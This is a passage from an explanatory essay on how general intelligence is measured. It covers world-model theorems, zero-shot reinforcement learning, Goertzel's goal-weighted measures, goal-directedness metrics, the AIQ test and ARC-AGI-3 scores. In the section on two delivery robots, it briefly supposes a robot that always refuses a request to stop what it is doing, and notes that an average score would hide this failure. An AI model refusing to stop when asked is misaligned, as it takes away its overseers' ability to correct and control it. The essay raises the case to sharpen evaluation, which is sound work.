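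Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility function over the variables it covers. An agent that pursues one goal well through every local change therefore contains enough information for many other goals. Those goals must concern variables that causally affect the original one, so mastering the umbrella decision wouldn't help with a goal about the cellar.

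An agent can contain this information without being able to take on a new goal. Someone else could learn from the walker's choices how clouds cause rain and use that to plan a picnic, but the walker herself may have no way to take in a new goal. So the theorem about changing worlds is compatible with an agent that only ever pursues one goal.

These changes also cover a much narrower range than the environments in universal intelligence. They are all variations on one world, and the agent learns which variation it faces. Legg and Hutter's class includes worlds that have nothing in common, and in most of them the agent isn't told which one it is in.

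### What folding does to the theorems

To fold the goals at the sticky door into environments, we could give the robot a reward of 1 for achieving the goal and hide the goal from it. All the environments would then look identical before its first action, so it would have to start the same way in all of them. If it always waved, it would succeed at most 3% of the time when $k = 0$, where the best agent succeeds 97% of the time. If it always beeped, it would do even worse when $k = 9$. The robot therefore couldn't meet the theorem's condition of a low failure rate. An environment's first observation could include the goal, but this would help only an agent that understood it.

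Folding also breaks the assumption that no mistake is permanent. The environment has to count the pushes and the successes to determine when to give the reward. Neither count can go down, so the agent can never return to an earlier state of the folded environment, even though it can always return to the door.

In the umbrella example, folding hides whether the walker's choice reveals a belief about rain or a goal. Suppose another walker hates getting wet and takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.4. If clouds bring rain with probability 0.64, she also switches at $m = 0.625$. An observer who doesn't know the two walkers' goals can't tell which walker holds which belief. Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the utility function.

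Richens and colleagues describe how any two of goal, world and behaviour can help find the third. Planning finds behaviour from a world and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the goal from behaviour and a world, and their own procedure finds the world from behaviour and a goal. All three need the goal and the world to be separate, which they aren't in a folded environment.

### Methods that reuse knowledge of a fixed world

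Engineers have built agents around the fact that knowledge of a fixed world serves many goals. Suppose a robot has two routines and knows how many visits each will make to two rooms:

| Routine | Kitchen visits | Lounge visits |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 2 | 5 |
| Go right | 4 | 1 |

If each kitchen visit earns a reward of 1, going right is better, by 4 to 2. If the reward moves to the lounge, going left is better, by 5 to 1. The robot can work out both answers without taking another step.

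Researchers call this set of expected future visits a successor measure, and usually give later visits less weight. Storing it for every pair of states is impractical in a large world. Successor features instead store expected future totals for a few properties of states, such as warmth or the presence of food, and work for any reward that is a weighted sum of those properties. But a person or another learning process has to choose the properties.

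Forward-backward representations learn the properties and the visits together, from experience without rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) sets out the method as a product of two matrices. Let $M^z$ hold the expected future visits under a policy labelled $z$, and let $R$ list the reward in every situation. Then

$$M^z = F_z^\top B, \qquad Q^z = M^z R = F_z^\top (BR).$$

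The backward matrix $B$ compresses the list of rewards, $R$, into a few numbers, $BR$, which serve as a code for the goal. The forward matrix $F_z$ predicts what each action will lead to under policy $z$. Multiplying $F_z$ by $BR$ gives $Q^z$, the value of each action. During training, each policy learns to choose the most valuable actions for the goal with code $z$. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent computes the reward's code and uses the matching policy.

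*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward representations have beaten successor features across a wider range of settings. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes an advantage to tracking future states directly, which removes the need to learn the basic features separately. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improved on the original versions by using more expressive neural networks.

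If goals are compressed into a code with fewer numbers than there are situations, some different goals must share a code, and the agent can't treat them differently. The 2026 work on soft representations also describes a case where acting uniformly at random is optimal but the standard method may not find that policy. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) adds that if designers know which tasks are likely, they should choose features for those tasks, and that there is no reason to expect forward-backward representations to be the best choice.

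That paper also stresses that these methods assume the agent knows the full reward function before it starts. They make it easy to change goals, but they leave out discovering the goal, which is part of universal intelligence.

They also depend on the world staying the same. If someone swaps the doors in the robot's building, the two rows of visits swap too. A robot that learned from both layouts without being able to tell them apart would expect three visits to each room whichever way it went, so it would have no basis for choosing.

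*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* found this kind of failure in standard forward-backward representations, which didn't generalise across changed floor plans or other hidden changes in how the world responded. Two modified versions did generalise, including one that bases its choices on a belief about the current dynamics. These results fit the theorems, since an agent that could handle new goals still needed something more to handle new worlds. In two of the tests, agents trained on 30 versions of a world and were tested on 20 new ones, and in a third the numbers were 16 and 4. But the new worlds resembled the training ones, so the results don't show that the modified agents would cope with an unfamiliar kind of change.

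### Do these agents really have world models?

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out that the agent in the 2024 theorem receives a description of every change, while real agents have to notice changes through their senses. A coauthor of the theorem agreed in the comments that this setup is unnatural, but replied that adapting without a description is strictly harder. Any agent that can adapt without one could also receive the description and ignore it, so the theorem covers that agent too.

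The reply succeeds, but it doesn't show that such agents exist. The walker who decides before looking outside cannot detect the weather machine. If nobody tells her its setting, no policy can keep her regret low at every setting, so no agent meets the theorem's conditions.

The post also calls the term "world model" misleading. The term normally means a part of the agent that the agent consults, but the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal diagram by asking the agent enough questions. The outsider also chooses the variables, so questioning the same doctor about salt and blood pressure or about diet and life expectancy would produce two different diagrams, and neither need match how the doctor thinks.

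Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own result, which they say proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The gigantic look-up table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent would have a world model in this sense if it listed a good first action for every goal. An observer could extract the probability that the sticky door opens from the table, but the table would have no separate world-model component to inspect.

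*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally cannot do well on every goal in a realistic world much bigger than itself. It therefore certifies an agent's knowledge only for the transitions that matter to goals the agent achieves. It makes no claim about other transitions, because poor results there could come from a wrong model or from bad planning with a correct one.

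## How do measures that keep goals separate work?

Measures that keep goals separate score an agent on combinations of a world and a goal, so anyone can see which goals it achieves in a given world. But someone has to choose how to describe the goals and how much each one counts. If the agent receives its goal as an input, it also has to understand the description.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

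Goertzel proposed the best-developed measure of this kind in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) and restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). He wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. Goertzel and Monroe add in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017) that he wanted to weigh the complexity of goals and environments "in a more balanced way" than Legg and Hutter do.

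In Goertzel's framework, a goal is a function that turns the history so far into a reward. At each step the agent updates its memory and acts, then receives an observation and a goal, along with the reward determined by the current goal.

Each world $d$ has a weight $\nu(d)$, and each goal $g$ has a weight $\gamma(g, d)$ that can depend on the world. For example, "water the plants" can have a high weight in a greenhouse and zero weight in a submarine. Goals also have natural time-scales, so $\tau_{g,d}(n)$ is 1 if $n$ steps is a sensible period for judging goal $g$ in world $d$, and 0 otherwise. For example, it makes sense to judge a chess player after a whole game but not after one move.

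If the agent has goal $g$ throughout a time interval $T$, its expected total reward in that interval is $V^\pi_{d,g,T}$. Its pragmatic general intelligence is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{d,\,g,\,T} \nu(d)\,\gamma(g,d)\,\tau_{g,d}(|T|)\,V^\pi_{d,g,T},$$

where $|T|$ is the length of the interval.

Goertzel applies the definition only where this sum is finite. This restriction is stronger than it looks because the formula has no weights for intervals. If ten steps is a sensible period, then steps 1 to 10, steps 2 to 11 and every later run of ten steps all count in full, so an agent that keeps earning reward for ever would have an infinite score. Giving the intervals weights that add up to 1, or judging each goal over a single interval, would solve this.

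### Efficiency and breadth

Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, takes account of the computing resources an agent uses. Let $\eta_{d,g,T}(Q)$ be the probability that the agent uses $Q$ units of resources. The new formula multiplies each term of the old one by

$$\sum_Q \frac{\eta_{d,g,T}(Q)}{Q},$$

which is the average of $1/Q$. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time using 10 units gets 0.06, while one that succeeds 90% of the time using 100 units gets only 0.009.

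Under the formula as written, an agent can raise its score by giving up early. Suppose an agent always succeeds and always uses 100 units of resources, so it scores 0.01. If it instead abandons half its attempts after 1 unit, its average success falls to 0.5, but its average of $1/Q$ rises to 0.505, and its score rises to about 0.25. This happens because the formula averages success and resource use separately. Dividing success by resources used within each attempt, and then averaging, would lower the score to 0.005. Goertzel also suggests treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives, to be balanced against achievement.

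His third measure, intellectual breadth, describes how widely an agent's success is spread. One multiplies the agent's success in each combination of world, goal and interval by that combination's weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The breadth is the entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

An agent that succeeds equally in four equally weighted combinations and fails in all others has a breadth of 2 bits. In the earlier grid of four buildings and four room colours, this gives the same breadth to all three agents that tied on their average score. But entropy has a property that separates them, because the total equals the spread over buildings plus the average spread over colours within a building:

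| Agent | Total breadth | Spread over buildings | Spread over colours within a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on one building | 2 bits | 0 | 2 |
| Always goes to red | 2 bits | 2 | 0 |
| Scattered successes | 2 bits | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Goertzel does not split the entropy this way, but his definition allows it because worlds and goals have separate labels. Breadth also doesn't measure how well the agent performs. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time in all 16 combinations has a breadth of 4 bits, twice the expert's.

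### Recovering universal intelligence

Universal intelligence is a limiting case of Goertzel's measure, although reaching it takes several assumptions. First, split every environment in Legg and Hutter's class into one world and one goal, allowing goals that give rewards at random. Each environment then appears exactly once. Next, choose the weights

$$\nu(d) = \sum_g 2^{-K(\mu_{d,g})}, \qquad \gamma(g,d) = \frac{2^{-K(\mu_{d,g})}}{\nu(d)},$$

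so that their product is $2^{-K(\mu_{d,g})}$. The weights of the worlds add up to less than 1, but rescaling them would multiply every agent's score by the same number.

Then count only the interval from step 1 to step $n$, and replace the agent's goal input with a blank. The score becomes

$$\Pi_n(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}[r_1 + \cdots + r_n].$$

Rewards in Legg and Hutter's framework are never negative and never total more than 1, so this sum rises towards $\Upsilon(\pi)$ as $n$ grows.

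Weighting worlds by $2^{-K(d)}$ and goals by $2^{-K(g \mid d)}$ would be simpler, but it would not give exactly the same measure, because a folded environment's complexity can be less than $K(d) + K(g \mid d)$.

Blanking the goal input affects the agent more than the other assumptions do, because it removes information the agent could have used. The others determine what to count. The best possible score can't be higher with the input blank than with the goal visible, because an agent that sees its goal can ignore it.

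Goertzel's weights can also be chosen in other ways. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, suggests averaging over utility functions weighted by simplicity, so that a tester doesn't need to know the agent's own utility function. It also suggests using data about our universe to update the weights on worlds, which would take most of the weight off worlds that contradict known physics.

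### Scoring an agent against one goal

A tester can also choose a single goal and ask how unusual it is to do as well as the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), define such a measure for agents that are part of the universe they reason about. In a simpler setting, where $U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$, the idea is

$$G_U(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr\bigl[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\bigr],$$

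where $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the score is 10 bits. Each extra bit means that such policies are half as common.

Kosoy and Appel define the measure using losses, which an agent tries to keep low, so their inequality is the reverse of the one for utilities. *PreDCA*, a post explaining a proposal by Kosoy that uses the measure, originally kept their inequality after switching to utilities. A reader noticed that this would give good agents scores near zero, and the author corrected it.

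Suppose the utility for the lock with a ten-digit binary code is the number of correct digits. A random policy enters ten random digits.

| Correct digits | Random policies that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 in 1,024 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 in 1,024 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 in 1,024 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | All | 0 bits |

Only the order of the outcomes matters, so raising the reward for ten correct digits from ten to a million would leave every score unchanged. The measure also gives no credit for goals that nobody can fail, so every agent scores 0 bits in Legg and Hutter's environment where the reward is always as high as possible.

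The result depends on the distribution of random policies. Kosoy and Appel suggest favouring simple ones, so a code of ten zeros would score fewer bits than an irregular code. High scores are also hard to estimate by sampling. A tester would need to sample about a trillion random policies, on average, to find one that matches an agent with 40 bits.

*Cognition all the way down 2.0*, by Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), compares costs instead of results. It defines a biological agent's efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a random walk's cost to the agent's, and applies this to how amoebae follow chemical signals. Someone guessing the lock's code at random, with repeats, needs 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that knows the code needs one, about three orders of magnitude fewer.

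A score against one goal covers only one combination of world and goal. A device that always enters 0110100101 scores 10 bits if that is the code, even if it can't read a request, but it may score 0 if the code changes. To find out whether people can redirect an agent, a tester has to change the goal and measure again.

### Working out the goal from behaviour

If nobody knows an agent's goal, we can't infer it just by finding a goal that the agent's behaviour achieves as well as possible, because such a goal always exists. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) notes that one can give any policy a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy.

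Kosoy's remedy is to charge for the goal's complexity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write the resulting measure as

$$A(\pi) = \sup_{u,\,M}\left(\min_{\pi' \text{ at least as good as } \pi} K(\pi') - K(u, M)\right).$$

Here $u$ is a candidate utility function, and $M$ is a reference machine that supplies the beliefs the agent supposedly acts on. The first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent by that standard, and the second is the length of the explanation.

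Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a 200-bit explanation fits it, and no program shorter than 900 bits performs as well, that explanation gives a score of 700. The explanation "it wants to do exactly what it does" takes about 1,000 bits and gives a score near 0. Beliefs invented to justify the behaviour, like those in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, also add bits to the explanation. Kosoy notes that changing the machine used to measure complexity shifts the score by at most a constant, a guarantee that universal intelligence lacks.

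But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible game is short, so it would get a low score even though it plays better than any human. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that accounts for limited computing power. It is also unclear when the method would identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two utility functions, the two must be essentially equivalent, but later reported that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

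Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) instead ask whether a system is better described as an agent with a goal or as a device that follows a rule. As Xu and Rivera summarise the method, it calculates how well each description predicts the observed actions:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the actions averaged over many possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over many possible devices.

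Suppose a robot on a grid takes ten steps to the right and reaches a lamp. Reaching the lamp is one of 100 equally likely goals, and a robot with that goal takes the best step 90% of the time. Ignoring the other goals, $M_g$ is $0.01 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.0035. A device that moves at random in four directions would take these ten steps less than once in a million tries, so if that were the only kind of device, the robot would almost certainly be an agent. But if 1% of devices always move right, $M_d$ is about 0.01, and the probability that the robot is an agent falls to 26%. Putting a wall in the way would help settle the question, because a robot whose goal is to reach the lamp goes round it.

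*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a certain utility function. The tester can supply one utility function or a set of candidates. The assumption allows for mistakes, so the system may choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best.

In a simple version of their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and chooses a direction. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of one half. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its choices perfectly, a gain of 1 bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the gain is 0.28 bits. If the cheese is on each side equally often, the hypothesis that the mouse wants to go left gains nothing. If the cheese were always on the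 left, the two hypotheses would predict equally well. Working out a goal therefore requires observing the agent in more than one situation.

Xu and Rivera's measure compares how often two random procedures produce a given policy. The first draws a random reward function and finds an optimal policy for it, while the second draws a policy at random. In a world of two rooms, where the agent can stay or switch, there are four policies. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. The first procedure therefore produces "go to room A" half the time, and the second produces it a quarter of the time. The policy's score is the ratio of the two, which is 2. "Always switch" scores 0 because it is never the best policy.

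In small simulated worlds, Xu and Rivera found that a classifier could often tell the two sources apart, and that the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place. Tests in a taxi-driving game were inconclusive. They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on either one word fragment per text or all of them. A classifier could tell these versions apart from their internal activity, even on a new set of maths problems. The training method therefore has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity, but this doesn't show that the model has a goal.

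Xu and Rivera suggest that their measure also reflects retargetability, because a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable. This doesn't follow if the policy has no goal input. In the two-room world, the policy "go to room A" is optimal for half of all reward functions, but it goes to room A even when someone wants it to go to room B.

Inferring a system's goal and changing it are separate problems. If a robot walks to the lamp in a hundred different mazes, that is strong evidence that its goal is to reach the lamp, but it doesn't show that the robot would go elsewhere if asked. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish mechanisms that store goals from behaviour that only looks goal-directed.

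### Two robots with the same average

Suppose two robots deliver parcels in three houses. The tester asks for delivery to the kitchen, the lounge or the garden, and a parcel can end up in only one of them. The table gives each robot's success rate for each request.

| Robot and house | Kitchen | Lounge | Garden | Average over goals | Worst goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, house 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
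| A, house 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| A, house 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| A, average over houses | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B, house 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| B, house 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| B, house 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| B, average over houses | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, both robots have a pragmatic general intelligence of 0.60. Averaging over goals shows that robot A does poorly in house 3, while robot B does equally well in every house. Averaging over houses shows that robot B never delivers to the garden, which someone who wanted parcels there couldn't tell from the overall score.

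The averages over goals also show whether a robot responds to requests at all. By the same reasoning as for the four buildings, a robot that ignored requests could average at most one third in a house. Robot B averages well above this in every house, so it does respond to requests, even though there is one it never fulfils. Robot A averages below one third in house 3, where a robot that ignored the request and chose a room at random could do slightly better.

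The worst case gives a stronger guarantee. If a robot's success rate is above one half for every goal in a house, people can retarget it between any two of those goals. When asked for the kitchen, it delivers there more than half the time, so it delivers to the lounge less than half the time. When asked for the lounge, the reverse is true. Robot A passes this test in houses 1 and 2. Robot B fails it in every house, although people can still switch it between the kitchen and the lounge. Like the thresholds for the four buildings, both tests require goals that exclude one another.

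A longer list of goals makes the average less informative about any one of them. A robot that fulfilled 99 of 100 equally weighted requests and always refused the other one would average 0.99. If the refused request was to stop what it was doing, that refusal could matter more than all the other results, and it would show up as a worst-case score of 0.

If agents are scored by their worst result across goals, adding one impossible goal reduces every agent's score to 0. The usual fix is to divide each success rate by the best any agent could achieve, as Richens and colleagues do with their failure rate, and to leave out goals no agent can achieve.

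### What does it cost to keep goals separate?

To fill in such a table, a tester needs a language for stating goals. Goertzel's definition gives the agent its goal as a function but does not specify how to write that function down. If one robot understands only English and another only Finnish, the choice of language could reverse their ranking. Deep Blue has no way to receive a request to lose, and a dog would need to learn the vocabulary before a test.

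The language also limits which goals people can express. In Kosoy and Appel's original framework, running fewer computations in the universe can never lower the agent's loss. The total destruction of the universe is therefore the worst possible outcome, so an agent could not have the goal of preventing something worse. Kosoy has since reported "a seemingly satisfactory solution" to this problem.

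People can also dispute the weights. If the garden has no weight and the other two rooms are weighted equally, robot B beats robot A by 0.90 to 0.62. If the garden has 80% of the weight and each other room has 10%, robot A wins by 0.58 to 0.18. Goertzel and Monroe concede that measures of this kind always depend on who defines complexity. Using the worst-case score avoids arguments about weights, but people still have to agree on which goals to include.

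The folded measure doesn't need a separate language or set of weights for goals, and the agent doesn't have to understand a request. The measure applies to anything that can act and receive observations and rewards, including a dog, a look-up table or a machine built by aliens. This is a good defence of folding if the purpose is to define intelligence for agents that may have nothing in common.

The folded measure also depends on choices about goals, including the choice of reference machine. Kosoy calls using a reward channel a choice of utility function, and "a very restrictive one".

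Which drawbacks are acceptable depends on what people want to know. Requiring English would be arbitrary in a definition meant to cover every possible mind. But if a delivery robot will take requests in English, a test that didn't check whether it understands them would miss one of the ways it could fail.

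## How do practical tests handle goals?

Agents are not told their goal in tests that approximate universal intelligence, or in ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark that places AI models in unfamiliar video games. In most of these tests, time spent working out the goal lowers the score, so a low score can mean that the agent never found the goal or couldn't achieve it. A high score rules out both failures, but it doesn't show how many goals the agent could achieve in any one world.

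### Drawing environments at random

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned universal intelligence into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. The test draws random programs in the language BF and averages the agent's rewards over them to produce a score called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Shorter programs are drawn more often, so the average needs no separate weights.

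In each round, the agent's action goes onto an input tape and the program runs. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second becomes the observation. Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round.

A few very short programs show how closely this ties goals to worlds. In BF, a comma reads a symbol, a full stop writes one, and plus and minus signs add and subtract 1. Suppose there are five symbols, 0 to 4, with 4 wrapping round to 0. The first symbol the program reads is the agent's latest action, and higher symbols mean higher rewards.

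| Program | Reward | Observation | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,..` | The action | The action | 4 |
| `,.+.` | The action | The action plus 1 | 4 |
| `,+..` | The action plus 1 | The action plus 1 | 3 |
| `,+.-.` | The action plus 1 | The action | 3 |

Compared with the first program, the second changes only the world, the third changes both the world and the goal, and the fourth changes only the goal. Because the reward comes first on the tape, changing the world alone takes one extra symbol, while changing the goal alone takes two, so the test draws the second program more often than the fourth. If the observation came first, changing the goal alone would take fewer symbols than changing the world alone. Legg and Veness also tried that order and got qualitatively the same results.

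A separate bit at the start of each program determines whether the test reverses that program's rewards. Legg and Veness added this bit so that an agent acting at random would score 0. Every other agent that ignores its rewards also scores 0, by the argument Alexander and Hutter later used to prove the same result for universal intelligence.

They tested six agents:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
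|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how valuable each action is after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation to AIXI |

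In episodes of 100,000 rounds, scores rose in the order of the table, from 0 for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. Shorter episodes lowered the scores of all the learning agents and changed MC-AIXI's place in the ranking, because its more complex model took longer to learn. AIQ therefore depends on how long an agent has to learn about its environment and its goal.

Freq ignores its observations and only learns which action gives the highest average reward, but this is enough to beat Random. A positive AIQ therefore shows that an agent responds to rewards, but not that it has learned much about its environment.

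A tester also can't easily list the goals an agent has achieved. Legg and Veness looked through the environment programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, while many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible.

### Do the results hold up?

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) reported repeating the experiments with new random programs. The best scores for Freq and the three Q agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length, and the agents' ranking by best score stayed the same. Compared with the original test, MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher in episodes of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000. Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI.

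Those settings greatly affect an agent's score. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI in the longest episodes, and their average AIQ was 47.5. One group of 16 averaged 26.8, and another group of 192 averaged 51.9. Two versions of the same agent can therefore differ by much more than the error in replicating a score.

Legg and Veness found that a larger set of symbols slowed learning but left the results qualitatively unchanged. Vadinský did not replicate this. As the number of symbols rose from 2 to 20, scores fell for every agent except Freq, and the ranking changed. The agents' settings may have suited five symbols too closely. With more symbols, agents also have to search longer for the rewarded action, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Freq has to make the same search.

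Vadinský published a replication of the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) and judged the test reliable but sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were small, which may mean that the environments were too simple. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2024), Vadinský and Zeman applied the test to two deep reinforcement learning methods. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as classical Q-learning, but scores differed greatly after short training.

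### Making the reward depend on the agent

Some random programs give rewards purely by chance, so no agent can do better than another. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed conditions to exclude such environments. Like Legg and Hutter, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe convey the goal through rewards.

Their first condition is reward sensitivity. Whatever the agent has done so far, there must be two ways to continue, each at most $n$ steps long, that lead to different total rewards. An agent can still make a mistake it can't undo, but its later actions must still be able to affect its reward. This condition excludes Hutter's heaven and hell.

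The condition also excludes some ordinary goals. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest scoring a loss in 45 moves higher than a loss in 25. This makes the environment more informative but changes the goal, since someone who cares only about winning has no reason to prolong a lost game. If the goal is to keep a roll of film unexposed, nothing the agent does after opening the canister can affect whether it succeeds, so this goal also fails the condition unless the tester adds another source of reward.

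The second condition is balance. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random agent's expected total reward must be 0 in each environment. In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells, which hold a white ball, a black ball and nothing, and has a button for each cell. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's cell −1, and the empty cell 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time, while the black ball is never in the first cell.

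The table adds the reward-reversed twin, in which the black ball earns 1 and the white ball −1:

| Strategy | Average reward in the original | Average reward in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always press button 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always press button 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always press button 3 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always follow the white ball | 1 | −1 |
| Learn from rewards which ball to follow | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

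A robot that always presses button 1 earns 0.5 in the original environment without responding to any reward, even though that environment is balanced. Balance removes the advantage of acting at random, but removing the advantage of every fixed routine requires pairing the environment with its twin.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also replace Legg and Hutter's capped total reward with an average reward per step. They object that a cap usually puts most of the reward in the early steps, which favours hasty agents. If the test is long enough, a one-off search for the goal barely lowers the agent's average.

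In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) also fold goals into environments, and propose drawing games at random from a game description language. Each test has a learning phase, in which the agent's search for the goal isn't scored, and then an evaluation phase, which is scored. The agent chooses when to switch and can't switch back.

With enough time in the learning phase, an agent could find the lock's ten-digit binary code, then enter it correctly every time and get the same score as an agent that knew the code from the start. This design separates finding a goal from achieving it without requiring the agent to understand a language. However, it works only if the game can restart, and an agent with too little time to find the goal still fails.

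Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo report that early experiments with these tests could distinguish between agents of the same kind but didn't place humans and machines on a correct scale. In one experiment, people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

### Games without instructions

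ARC-AGI-3 avoids that problem by using environments that people can work out. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation keeps their descriptive names private because they might hint at the goal.

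The player must discover each level's win condition and meet it to end the level. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, but the foundation checks that a million random moves do not win the later ones. Later levels combine what the player has learned into harder puzzles, so finding the goal once can help on several levels, much as learning the pattern of flipped digits on one lock helped with the next.

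In every game, the foundation gives AI models the same prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This resembles Legg and Hutter's set-up, where the task is always to collect reward.

People also determine which goals are in the benchmark. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation considers including it only if at least two of them complete every level. This filters out goals that people can't guess, so the games favour goals that seem natural to humans rather than goals with short programs.

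The score compares an agent with people who are also playing for the first time. If a typical successful player completes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limited bonus for using fewer actions than the human baseline. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 to 5, so an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The foundation stops an agent that takes more than five times as many actions as the human baseline.

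Every action counts, whether the agent is exploring or carrying out a plan. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level, 10 to work out what to do and 10 to do it:

| Agent | Actions to work out the level | Actions to complete it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as people | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Slow to find the goal | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Slow to achieve it | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The last two agents have different weaknesses but the same score. Telling them the goal would probably help the first of the two much more.

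### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

AI models went from failing almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 to perfect scores within 2026:

| Date | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at launch | 0.5% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 18 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
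| 4 December 2026 | Tufa Labs' competition entry | Offline, on separate private games | 72.56% |

The dates for the Astra models are the dates of the reports. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The model turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking their state and planning moves. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the Provider Adapter to reach that score, and gives the competition result.

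The standard set-up for GPT-6 Astra carries forward notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

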